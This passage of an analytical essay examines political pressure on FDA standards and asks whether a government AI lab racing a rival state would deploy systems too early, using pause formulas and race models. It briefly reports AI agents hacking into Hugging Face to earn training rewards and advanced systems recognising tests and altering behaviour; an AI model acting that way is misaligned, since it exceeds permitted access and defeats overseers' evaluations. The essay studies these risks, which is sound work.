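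Licensing the vaccine did not end the legal argument, because the vials in American clinics still carried the EUA label. The FDA said that the licensed version, called Comirnaty, had the same formulation and that doctors could use the two interchangeably, but that they were "legally distinct". The Pentagon told its medics to treat the EUA vials as licensed, and service members sued. Their objection had substance, because a licence also covers the factory and the way it makes each batch. But many of the EUA vials came from batches made to the licensed specification, so the medical risk was hard to see. In November 2021 a federal judge in Florida doubted the Pentagon's claim that the label made no difference, but refused to block the mandate.

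Mendez's argument fit COVID-19 less well than nerve gas. Most troops were young and healthy, so few were likely to die without the vaccine. The strongest argument for requiring it was that an infected soldier could put a ship or a unit out of action, but that argument weakened once the Omicron variant began infecting many vaccinated people too. The military discharged more than 8,000 people for refusing the vaccine. In December 2022 Congress ordered the Pentagon to rescind the mandate, and Austin rescinded it in January 2023.

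Congress did not require the services to take anyone back, and by that October only 43 of those discharged had rejoined. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order that called the mandate "unfair, overbroad, and completely unnecessary". It offered reinstatement with back pay to everyone the military had discharged solely for refusing the vaccine, according to NGAUS's *Four New Executive Actions Related to Military, Service Members* (2025). The order did not change the FDA's licence, on which the mandate had rested.

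## Which arrangements protect a regulator's standards, and how strong are they now?

Buffers are rules, bodies or practices that make it harder for political pressure to change a regulator's decision. A few take away a politician's power to interfere, but most only make interference easier to notice. Many of the buffers around the FDA are as easy to remove as the executive order that gives the agency a say over soldiers' consent.

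Suppose a scandal over an early approval would hurt a president four times as much as the approval would help him. Interfering is then worthwhile for him only if the chance of a scandal is below 25 per cent. A published rule or a public meeting can raise the chance above that. But these protections do little if his supporters would applaud the interference, because the scandal would then do him little harm.

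### Publishing the criterion first

The best evidence that any arrangement protects a regulator's standards comes from 2020, when the FDA authorised two COVID-19 treatments without a criterion set in advance but kept its two-month follow-up rule for vaccines. The same president pressed the same commissioner in both cases, a few months apart, so the cases are fairly comparable, though the vaccine makers had their own reasons to wait.

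A government can get round such a rule by blocking its publication, as the White House tried to do, or by writing a weak one early, as Russia did. An agency can also decide that the rule doesn't apply to the product in front of it. The FDA long held that sweet flavours attract children, so a company selling flavoured vapes had to show that they helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. In May 2026 it authorised fruit-flavoured vapes for the first time, from a small company called Glas. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) reports that smokers who tried Glas's vapes were much more likely to give up cigarettes over three months, but that the mango and blueberry versions did not do significantly better than the tobacco one.

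FDA staff wrote that Glas "did not have to demonstrate added adult benefit", because users unlock each device with a phone app that checks their age. That may be a good reason, but the memo was only six pages long, appeared more than a month after the decision, and left out how many smokers Glas had studied. (The FDA's 2025 memo on Juul's menthol vapes was more than 90 pages long.) If 20 per cent of smokers switch with a tobacco flavour and 25 per cent with mango, a study needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Without knowing how many smokers Glas studied, nobody can tell whether the fruit flavours had no advantage or the study was too small to find one. Because the criterion was public, outsiders could see that the agency had set it aside, but they couldn't check whether the agency was right to do so.

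### Committees that meet in public

Outside advisers don't depend on the agency for their careers, and when they question the data in public, a decision that ignores them becomes news. In 2021 their votes helped narrow the White House's booster plan. But that same year the FDA approved aducanumab against its advisers' vote and licensed Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine without calling a meeting of advisers.

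A government can also replace the advisers. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine committee and named eight replacements two days later. He said the old members had too many ties to vaccine companies. Such ties are a fair concern, but members already had to declare them and sit out the votes they affected. Kennedy could have removed the worst cases individually, while replacing everyone at once let him choose members for their opinions.

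The FDA's advisory committees have met less often. In BioSpace's *US senators grill FDA nominee Overton on ability to ‘stand up’*, Democratic senator Chris Murphy says that since January 2025 the administration had eliminated 27 per cent of advisory committees and the rest had held 72 per cent fewer meetings. The tobacco committee did not meet or vote on the flavoured vape policy. Meetings picked up in 2026 under acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas, who put a cell therapy for muscular dystrophy and a cancer treatment before advisers.

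### Reviewers who sign their names

When career staff write down their conclusions, a superior who disagrees has to overrule them on the record. In 2011 the FDA commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, decided to allow over-the-counter sales of an emergency contraceptive without an age limit, and Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary in a Democratic administration, overruled her. BioSpace's *Seven Former FDA Commissioners Offer Reasons for Agency Independence* cites the case as an example of politics overriding science. In 2013 a federal judge called Sebelius's decision politically motivated and ordered the FDA to lift the limit. The staff's written conclusions had made her decision much harder to defend in court.

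Career officials can also threaten to resign, but the threat is useless if their superiors want them gone. Peter Marks made that threat in August 2020, when the White House needed the public to trust a vaccine. In March 2025 he resigned, reportedly after officials told him to resign or be fired. In his resignation letter he accused Kennedy of wanting "subservient confirmation of his misinformation and lies". The department replied that Marks had no place at the FDA if he would not support its plans for better science and more openness.

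A government can also bypass career staff by reassigning a review, as Marks himself did to his vaccine reviewers in 2021, or by cutting the number of staff. The FDA has lost about a fifth of its employees since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times article *FDA nominee voices support for vaccines at Senate hearing*.

### Monitors who see the data first

During a large trial, usually only an independent board can compare results between the groups, so ministers have no early results to announce. The board can also correct the company. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine had been 79 per cent effective in its American trial. Within a day the board warned federal officials that the company might have used outdated data, and later that week AstraZeneca lowered the figure to 76 per cent.

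Monitoring boards depend on the company for trial data. Pfizer's board could not analyse the first 32 cases in October 2020 because the company had stopped testing participants' samples. A government can avoid a board altogether by giving out the product without a controlled trial, as the United States did with convalescent plasma, or by approving it before that trial starts, as Russia did with Sputnik V.

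### A complaints procedure that nobody used

Federal agencies have had scientific integrity policies since about 2010. GAO's *Scientific Integrity* (2022) examined four health agencies, including the FDA and the CDC, and found that none had defined political interference or told staff how to report it. The four agencies had no record of a formal internal complaint about political interference between 2010 and 2021, a period that includes the FDA's decisions on hydroxychloroquine, convalescent plasma and COVID-19 boosters.

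GAO interviewed 16 employees and opened a confidential hotline, and people at three of the agencies described incidents that they considered interference. They had not reported the incidents because they feared retaliation, did not know how to complain, or assumed that their leaders already knew. A few thought that interference had led to altered or suppressed findings. GAO did not verify the incidents, and it interviewed too few people to show how common they were. But the accounts do show that the lack of complaints was not evidence that there had been no interference.

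The FDA added a definition of political interference and a procedure for reporting it in December 2023. Training is optional, and by March 2025 only 120 FDA employees, well under 1 per cent, had taken it. At the preparedness office, which includes BARDA, seven had. Rick Bright, BARDA's former director, had taken his complaint about hydroxychloroquine outside the department, to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. The complaint helped Bright, but the settlement, which the Office announced in August 2021, came more than a year after the FDA had revoked the drug's authorisation.

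### Can Congress protect the FDA's head from dismissal?

The FDA commissioner has never had legal protection against dismissal. In January 2019 seven former commissioners from both parties, including Frank Young and David Kessler, who had run the agency during the AIDS crisis, asked Congress to take the FDA out of the health department and make it independent. Califf, Hamburg and colleagues (2019) argue in *Seven Former FDA Commissioners* that this would make regulation more consistent and more scientific. Other former officials replied in *FDA reform* (Health Affairs Blog, 2019) that they also wanted less meddling by the department and the White House budget office, but that a separate agency would create other problems.

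On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court probably ruled out the strongest version of the commissioners' idea. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it held by six votes to three that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, without giving a reason. Congress had allowed dismissal only for causes such as neglect of duty, and the Court had upheld that limit in 1935. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning that an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues in the government's name, and that the Constitution gives that power to the president. The FDA also writes binding rules, so the same reasoning would probably defeat a law protecting its head from dismissal.

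The same day, the court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". The dissenting justices asked why only monetary policy should get an exemption. The FDA has no comparable tradition.

The court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint, and its ruling may also affect civil service protections. That question matters more to the FDA than what happens to the FTC's commissioners, because the answer will determine how secure drug reviewers' jobs are.

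Congress can still set procedures. It could, for example, put the FDA under a five-member board with at most three members from one party, and require four votes to depart from a published criterion. The president could respond by dismissing the minority members. If the law then stopped the board from acting without them, nobody could approve anything, which in an epidemic might be worse than political interference.

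### The Senate, the states and the courts

The Senate can reject a nominee, but it can't easily hold one to promises made before confirmation. At a hearing in September 2026 Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chaired the health committee, complained that Kennedy had broken guarantees he gave before his own confirmation and had excused this by saying the president told him to. Cassidy asked Heidi Overton, the nominee for commissioner, what she would do in that position. She said she would follow the law and give the president her best advice. Her answer committed her to little, since the law gives a commissioner no right to refuse the secretary.

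The Straits Times reports that the White House withdrew her nomination before a committee vote due on 18 November because she lacked support. Besides the disputes over vapes and the abortion pill, Cassidy had criticised her for helping to write an executive order on vaccines. The Senate had shown it could stop a nominee, but the agency then got another acting head, who needed no vote. Cassidy had told CBS News that a series of short-term leaders would probably be more open to the secretary's influence than an imperfect commissioner with time to establish some independence.

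The vaccine order President Trump signed on 10 August called for cutting the number of vaccines recommended for every child from 17 to 11, and for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella shot into three, given at separate visits. No company sells the separate shots in the United States, and they could take years to become available (NPR's *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids* (2026)). If 95 per cent of families keep any given appointment, about 86 per cent of children would get all three shots.

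Trump called the order a victory for parents' rights and "gold standard science", and again suggested that vaccines might be linked to autism, which decades of studies have ruled out. The administration had also argued that the United States should look at how comparable countries vaccinate, which is a more reasonable starting point. The Associated Press's *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines* (2026) quotes Cassidy, a doctor, as saying that the president "does not have the expertise to make these changes".

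Checks outside the federal health agencies limited the order's effect. In March, a federal court had blocked the health department's first attempt at the cut from 17 to 11. States decide which vaccines schoolchildren need, although the order told the Justice Department to challenge some of their rules. An infectious disease physician writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Executive Order on Vaccines Bypasses an Evidence‑Based Process* (2026) that every vaccine on the schedule was still available and covered by insurance. Courts are not always this quick or reliable. The appeals court ruled on the Gulf War consent rule months after the war ended.

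Foreign regulators and companies can uphold a standard that the home agency has dropped. Foreign regulators did so with Sputnik V, and American vaccine makers backed the FDA's two-month rule. But a foreign regulator can't stop a government from approving a product at home, and companies lobby for weaker standards when a weak product would still sell.

### Reputation as a source of power

Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) explains the FDA's power by its reputation, meaning the beliefs that doctors, patients, companies, judges, legislators and foreign regulators hold about its abilities and duties. If these groups believe that the FDA is careful and competent, they follow its decisions without checking them, and a politician who overrules it faces opposition from all of them.

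The FDA owes much of its reputation to Frances Kelsey, a reviewer who from 1960 refused to clear the sedative thalidomide despite repeated pressure from its American distributor. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Newspaper reports of her story in 1962 helped to pass that year's law requiring proof that drugs are effective. That reputation helped Stephen Hahn protect the vaccine guidance in 2020, because the White House needed public trust in the FDA to persuade Americans to take the vaccine.

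The protection disappears when a government doesn't need the regulator's reputation. Kennedy had criticised vaccines and the agencies that recommend them for years before he took office. If doctors distrust a shorter vaccine schedule, that does him much less harm than distrust of a new vaccine would have done Trump in 2020. However, doctors can follow other advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics continued to recommend the full schedule in 2026, so the administration could change federal advice without changing what most paediatricians told parents.

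Carpenter's theory is hard to test because concern for reputation can explain both caution and haste. An agency may wait because people remember bad approvals, or hurry because patients are complaining. The theory is more convincing when it explains why politicians hesitate to overrule the FDA than when it predicts what the FDA will do.

### Who overruled whom on vapes?

Glas applied in 2021 for authorisation of its vapes, and the FDA at first rejected the application. In February 2026 the agency's scientists reversed their position and signed off on several flavours, but a senior official under Commissioner Marty Makary blocked the decision. The FDA authorised the vapes in early May, and Makary resigned on 12 May. CBS News' *Marty Makary resigns as FDA commissioner after internal tensions* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the authorisation came only after Trump pressed Makary. Makary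 says he refused to approve the vapes, and he blames tobacco lobbyists. Trump said only that Makary "was having some difficulty" (Michigan Public's *FDA commissioner resigns after tumultuous tenure* (2026)).

Calley Means, a former adviser to Kennedy, accused Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, and her deputy James Blair of pushing for fruit-flavoured vapes to please donors. He claims that officials told him, "We need their money for the midterms". Nobody has independently substantiated this (Tobacco Reporter's *Former Kennedy Adviser Accuses Administration of Accommodating Vape Industry* (2026)). Blair said that his job was to make the FDA answer applications within six months, as the law requires, and that he had not promoted flavoured vapes (CBS News' *Former RFK Jr. adviser accuses Susie Wiles, other Trump officials of corruption*). Wiles denied Means's claim that she had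 arranged for tobacco lobbyists to meet the president at his golf course.

The administration has a better case than Makary's account suggests. The FDA had taken far longer than six months, Trump had promised voters in 2024 to "save" vaping, and Overton could truthfully say that the agency's scientists backed the decision. Makary was a political appointee, and his office had overridden them. But two people familiar with the process told CBS News that Trump also wanted more flavoured vapes on the market, so the pressure concerned the outcome as well as the deadline. The agency probably relaxed its standard on flavours. The pressure on Makary can't explain why the scientists signed off in February, though they may have known what the president wanted.

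### Do buffers keep voters out?

In *Slaughter*, Chief Justice John Roberts made the democratic case against protecting officials from dismissal. He wrote that officials "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can dismiss them (Mayer Brown (2026)). A protected agency can be slow or wrong for years, and the AIDS patients who protested in 1988 would not have wanted an FDA that could ignore them. Protection from dismissal would have let Makary keep blocking a product that his own scientists had accepted. It would also protect whoever holds the job when a new president arrives, including an appointee chosen for opposing vaccines.

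Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine may be another example. In early 2026 the FDA said it would refuse to consider the application, then reversed itself about a week later. Means alleges that Overton, then a White House aide, told Makary she couldn't help him with other policies unless he approved the vaccine, although he thought the science did not support it. The FDA approved it in August for people aged 50 and over, after trials found it slightly more effective than the standard shot. If Means is right, White House pressure helped get a useful vaccine approved in a department whose secretary had cancelled 22 mRNA projects.

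The objection is strong against limits on dismissal but weak against published criteria, open meetings and signed reviews. An elected government can still change a standard under those rules, but it has to do so openly, so voters know who is responsible.

### Ranking the buffers

Buffers inside the government also tend to fail together, because the health secretary has authority over the commissioner, the advisory committees, the centre directors and the officials who investigate complaints. If each of these four had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail about 6 per cent of the time. But a secretary willing to use that authority fully could disable them all at once, so the chance of losing all four would be much closer to 50 per cent. Courts, states, companies and foreign regulators are harder to disable because no single official controls them.

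The table puts the buffers with the best evidence first.

| Buffer | Held | Gave way | Evidence that it works | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion published in advance | COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | Fruit-flavoured vapes, 2026 | Fairly strong, from contrasting decisions in one year | In use, but the FDA makes exceptions |
| Courts, states and the Senate | Childhood vaccine schedule, 2026 | Gulf War consent rule, 1991 | Moderate; courts are often slow | The most active check |
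| Companies and foreign regulators | Vaccine makers, 2020 | Aducanumab, 2021 | Moderate; companies help only when a bad product would hurt them | Foreign agencies remain outside US control |
| Open advisory committees | Boosters, 2021 | Aducanumab, 2021 | Moderate | Fewer meetings, with a partial recovery |
| Independent trial monitors | AstraZeneca, 2021 | Plasma, 2020 | Good inside a trial, none outside one | Little tested since 2021 |
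| Reputation | COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | Vaccine advice, 2025–26 | Plausible, but hard to separate from the others | Weaker with this administration |
| Sign-off by career staff | Marks's threat to resign, 2020 | Pfizer's licence, 2021 | Mixed | Weakened by departures |
| Limits on dismissal | Federal Reserve, 2026 | FTC, 2026 | Never tested at the FDA | None for the commissioner; unclear for staff |
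| Scientific integrity rules | Bright's settlement, 2021 | No internal complaints, 2010–21 | Weak | Better written, but few staff trained |

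## Would a race with a rival state push a government AI lab to deploy too early?

When Russia's health ministry registered the COVID-19 vaccine Sputnik V, the government was judging its own product. A government that built advanced AI in its own laboratory to beat a rival would be doing the same. The United States has no equivalent of the FDA for AI, so the laboratory could deploy an advanced system without an outside agency's approval.

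### Proposals for a public AI lab

Most proposals for a government AI lab aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, or at superintelligence, which would be far better than any person. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman thought the idea was gaining influence in Washington but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much.

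Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would not have to nationalise the AI companies, because they could "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. Besides beating China, his reasons for a government project were that companies couldn't protect their models from Chinese spies, that no chief executive should control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies might neglect safety. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, and expects it to be safer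 and less adversarial than a national project.

In 2026 the US government was mainly a customer of the AI companies. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, planned to give companies' models to its three million civilian and military staff. It wanted each new model in use within 30 days of public release. The strategy also mentions the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that is building a shared computing platform for science, but this is quite different from a laboratory racing to AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

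### Research, military and public use

A laboratory can use a new AI system for its own research, hand it to the armed forces or release it to the public. A race would push hardest towards using it for research, because AI that speeds up AI research helps to build the next system, which speeds up research further. A laboratory that holds its best system back for three months may therefore delay its later systems by more than three months.

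Releasing a system to the public does little to help a state beat a rival and may help the rival catch up. Aschenbrenner expects the government to keep military uses for itself, and he expects companies to develop most civilian products once the danger has passed. A public lab might therefore be slower than a company to release a chatbot but quicker to let an untested system write its successor's code.

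Outsiders would find it hard to notice if a lab started using a system in its research too early, since there would be no customers and no launch. But unreleased systems can still do damage. In 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), they hacked into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn the rewards that developers use in training.

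### Why a race might make the lab hurry

The argument that a race would lead to early deployment has four premises:

1. The government funds the lab to beat a rival state.
2. The lab's leaders therefore count delay as a loss.
3. Nobody outside can refuse them.
4. The evidence of danger is ambiguous enough for pressure to decide.

If all four conditions hold, the lab will probably deploy systems sooner than it would without a rival. That is not necessarily too soon, because losing to a reckless rival could be worse than the risk of deploying sooner.

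### Is there really a race?

American officials talk as if the United States were in a race with a rival state. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's September 2026 claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But a government could give a laboratory a different purpose. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning.

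Governments have also been wrong about races. Belfield's earlier essay *Are you really in a race?* describes how fear of a German atomic bomb drove scientists to join the Manhattan Project. Germany had decided against a large atomic programme in June 1942, partly because it expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. In the late 1950s the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1961. In June 1961 the estimate was four, while the United States had about forty. By then the United States had rushed to build missiles, which intensified the arms race.

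Belfield acknowledges that governments have underestimated rivals too. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years, with the help of spies. Starting the Manhattan Project seems reasonable given what scientists knew in 1939, since Germans had been the first to split the atom. The failure to stop and reconsider is harder to defend. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and that July, 70 scientists recalled in a petition that the project's purpose had been defence against the Nazis. The United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima three weeks later.

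The evidence on whether China is racing is mixed. Supporters of racing point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, but Alibaba is a company, not a state project. An American government lab could also create the race it feared by prompting China to set up its own.

### Would the lab's leaders count delay as a loss?

The Pentagon's AI strategy suggests that a race would push a government lab to deploy too early. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.) He listed testing and certification rules among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.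 He also ordered monthly reports on how fast the flagship projects were deploying AI.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by how quickly it adopts AI rather than how well the AI works. That is a little unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of the effect on missions. He was writing about buying companies' models, not building superintelligence, and he did not define "imperfect alignment". Speed is a sensible priority for software that summarises documents, but less so for AI that helps to plan and carry out attacks, which the strategy also covers.

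Another administration document, however, the president's memo on AI and national security, requires systems to be reliable, robust in unexpected conditions, steerable and controllable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A government that talks about a race can therefore still set a standard, though requiring systems to be controllable is easier than deciding whether a particular system is.

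A race would also reverse the pattern of blame that makes drug regulators cautious. The head of a laboratory that exists to beat China would have to explain every month of delay to the president, but a risk that happened to cause no harm might never be discovered.

### Could anybody refuse?

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" of the models. A company can refuse those terms, but a government laboratory can't. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that nobody has settled whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides which uses are lawful. The administration has also brought national security testing of models in-house, whereas President Biden's framework relied on voluntary tests through a civilian standards agency.

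Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), add that a single project would leave fewer outsiders, such as competing companies, with the expertise to spot wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. In 2020, Pfizer helped the FDA keep its vaccine rule by refusing to side with the White House, but a government AI lab would have no outside company in that position.

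Aschenbrenner trusts the existing checks on the American government, such as courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders, and notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. But these checks work better against abuse of power than against haste, because an order to start a training run too early would not be illegal. Katzke and Futerman also think that a racing laboratory would have to work in secret, so most people who might object would not know there was a decision to make.

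Rival states might intervene more dangerously, by sabotaging the lab. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue against an American Manhattan Project for AI because rivals would probably try to stop it before they lost the race. They expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher think this deterrence could keep progress slow, but only while states can monitor and sabotage one another's projects, and they rate the risk of war as high.

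### How clear would the warning signs be?

Aschenbrenner imagines a lab whose safety measurements have become hard to interpret. Its leaders could delay the next training run by three months, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He is confident that a government project would handle this better than start-ups would, but not that it would handle it well.

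Test results may not settle such a question. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, that a dangerous system passes the test 90 per cent of the time because it recognises the test, and that a safe one passes 99 per cent of the time. A pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 9 per cent, but a failure raises it to about 53 per cent. A laboratory should therefore take a bad result much more seriously than a good one. Leaders in a hurry may instead give more weight to a good result, and could truthfully say that the system had passed.

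Experts also disagree on the starting figure for the risk, so a president could find a respectable adviser to support whichever decision he preferred. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt, consider loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Hadshar, which found it hard to be very confident that the risk was either large or zero.

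Intelligence about the rival may also be ambiguous, as the missile estimates were. Strong evidence of danger would probably stop even leaders who wanted to race, because an AI system that escaped control would threaten their own country too. The pressure would matter most when the evidence about the system's safety was unclear.

### What might slow the lab down?

A single national laboratory would have the advantage of ending the race between American companies. But Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could remove much of that race anyway, and that competition sometimes rewards companies for being safer. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high for both a US national project and lightly regulated companies, though they think a national project would be much better at keeping dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists.

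Pooling the companies' chips could also lengthen the American lead and allow more time for safety work. If a merger turned a six-month lead into a year, the laboratory could pause for six months and still be six months ahead. But China might merge its own projects in response, or steal the model. Hadshar and Davidson also suspect that a pause could become politically harder even with a longer lead, because the government would have justified the merger by the need to beat China. They call the overall effect of centralising very unclear, and lean against centralising mainly because it would concentrate power.

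A public lab would have no investors to satisfy, so it would have less reason than a company to release products early. But it would still depend on Congress for money, and if it had promised to beat China, it would need to show progress.

Bureaucracy might slow things down too. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research. His colleague Leo Szilard thought that official delays had set the work back by at least a year. But the United States had a bomb less than four years after it launched the full project in December 1941. Bureaucracy seems to slow a project mainly until a president takes an interest, and the delay does not necessarily mean that officials are being careful.

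The most serious reply is that delay could be the worse mistake. If an American pause let a less careful state win the race, it might only change whose system gets out of control.

### When should the lab pause?

Let r be the amount by which a pause cuts the chance of catastrophe, and D the cost of a catastrophe. Let q be the amount by which it raises the chance that the rival wins, and W the cost of that. The laboratory should pause when

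r·D > q·W

Suppose a three-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. The pause would also raise the rival's chance of winning by 4 percentage points, and a rival victory would do 30 units of harm. The pause then prevents 2 units of expected harm and adds 1.2, so the laboratory should pause. If advisers influenced by talk of a race instead estimate a 10-point rise and 60 units of harm, the pause appears to add 6 units, and the laboratory carries on even though nobody has learned anything new about the risk of catastrophe.

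Even a small error in q could change the decision, and the forecasts of Soviet missiles were far more than 50 times too high. With W at 30 units, the laboratory should carry on if q is above 6.7 points, instead of 4. The true q also depends on the lead, so a three-month pause would do little harm if the rival is two years behind.

Katzke and Futerman would object to raising W alone. An AI system that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower America's if it escaped control, so D is very large too. AI would have to improve extremely fast to give its owner such an advantage before other states caught up, leaving little time to work out how to control it. If a pause therefore cut the chance of catastrophe by 7 points instead of 2, it would save 7 units and the laboratory should pause after all.

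The result of the formula also depends on how the system would be used. Delaying a public release adds almost nothing to q, so even a small safety gain justifies waiting, but keeping the system from the laboratory's own researchers could add a lot.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of the choice between building superintelligence and not building it at all. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build if it doesn't. If it counts each outcome as 100 units of harm, building has an expected harm of 10 and holding back has an expected harm of 20, so it builds. It would hold back if it thought China building superintelligence was less than half as bad as losing control.

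The example assumes that China cannot win if the United States builds. If China would still win 15 per cent of the time, building would cut its chance by only 5 points and cause a loss of control in about 8.5 per cent of cases (a tenth of the 85 per cent that the United States wins). Restraint would then be better. An agreement with inspections could also make restraint better. Under the original assumption, if the agreement cut the chance that China built superintelligence from 20 per cent to 8, restraint would prevent a loss of 10 units and cause a loss of 8.

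### What formal race models add

The pause formula holds the rival's behaviour fixed, while game theory models how each side responds to the other. The usual argument for racing is that "if we don't build it, they will". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, sets out this logic to dispute it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced than that both did.

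Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to reverse these last two payoffs.) On those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will. But if the payoff for being the only one to hold back is a disastrous −50, it needs to be 86 per cent sure. Race framing can therefore raise the trust needed to hold back from a modest level to one that few diplomats could secure.

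Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state less likely to win. Their formulas give the following thresholds for two evenly matched states. Each threshold is the ratio of the harm from losing control to the benefit of a safe victory above which a state should pause.

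| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about who will win | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage 30 per cent smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each should do what it expects the other to do. The top row applies to leaders who believe that the winner takes all and a short sprint will decide who wins, and it is where pausing is hardest to justify.

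The model also supports the case for a longer lead. In the top row, a state with an 88 per cent chance of winning if both sides made the same choice should pause, even against a racing rival, once losing control is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. That threshold is down from 8.9 times. Its weaker rival may keep racing to catch up, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner fears.

The 15 per cent figure is a guess that Roussel and colleagues take from surveys of AI researchers. A real pause would not remove all the danger. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. The direction of the results is more credible than the exact thresholds.

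In an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, as summarised by Roussel and colleagues, competitors take more risks when they know too much about one another's progress. This seems to contradict Belfield, who wants governments to find out whether they are in a race at all. Both can be right, because a government has reason to slow down if it learns that its rival isn't racing, but reason to cut corners if it learns that the rival is one month behind.

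Researchers at RAND have also modeled the race to AGI. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, accounts for the returns that states earn along the way and their beliefs about how soon AGI will arrive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

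Models like these usually treat each state as a single decision-maker that weighs its national interest. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American presidents also have to win elections every four years. A president might think a loss of control would be ten times as bad as victory would be good and still refuse to pause, if he expected the catastrophe to come after he left office and the headlines about China's lead to come before the next election.

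## What would let a public AI lab hold a safety standard under pressure?

A president facing an election will want the government's AI lab to keep going. The FDA resisted similar pressure in the autumn of 2020, partly because it had told vaccine makers months earlier how long they had to monitor trial volunteers. A public AI lab could also try setting its requirements in advance, but drug regulation doesn't transfer to AI very well.

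### How far does drug regulation carry over?

Unlike the FDA, which judges products that other people make, a public AI lab would judge its own, and the official who had promised to beat China would be in charge of both building the AI and judging its safety. The FDA's record is discouraging on this point, because in both cases where it gave in to pressure on COVID-19 treatments, the applicant was another part of the government.

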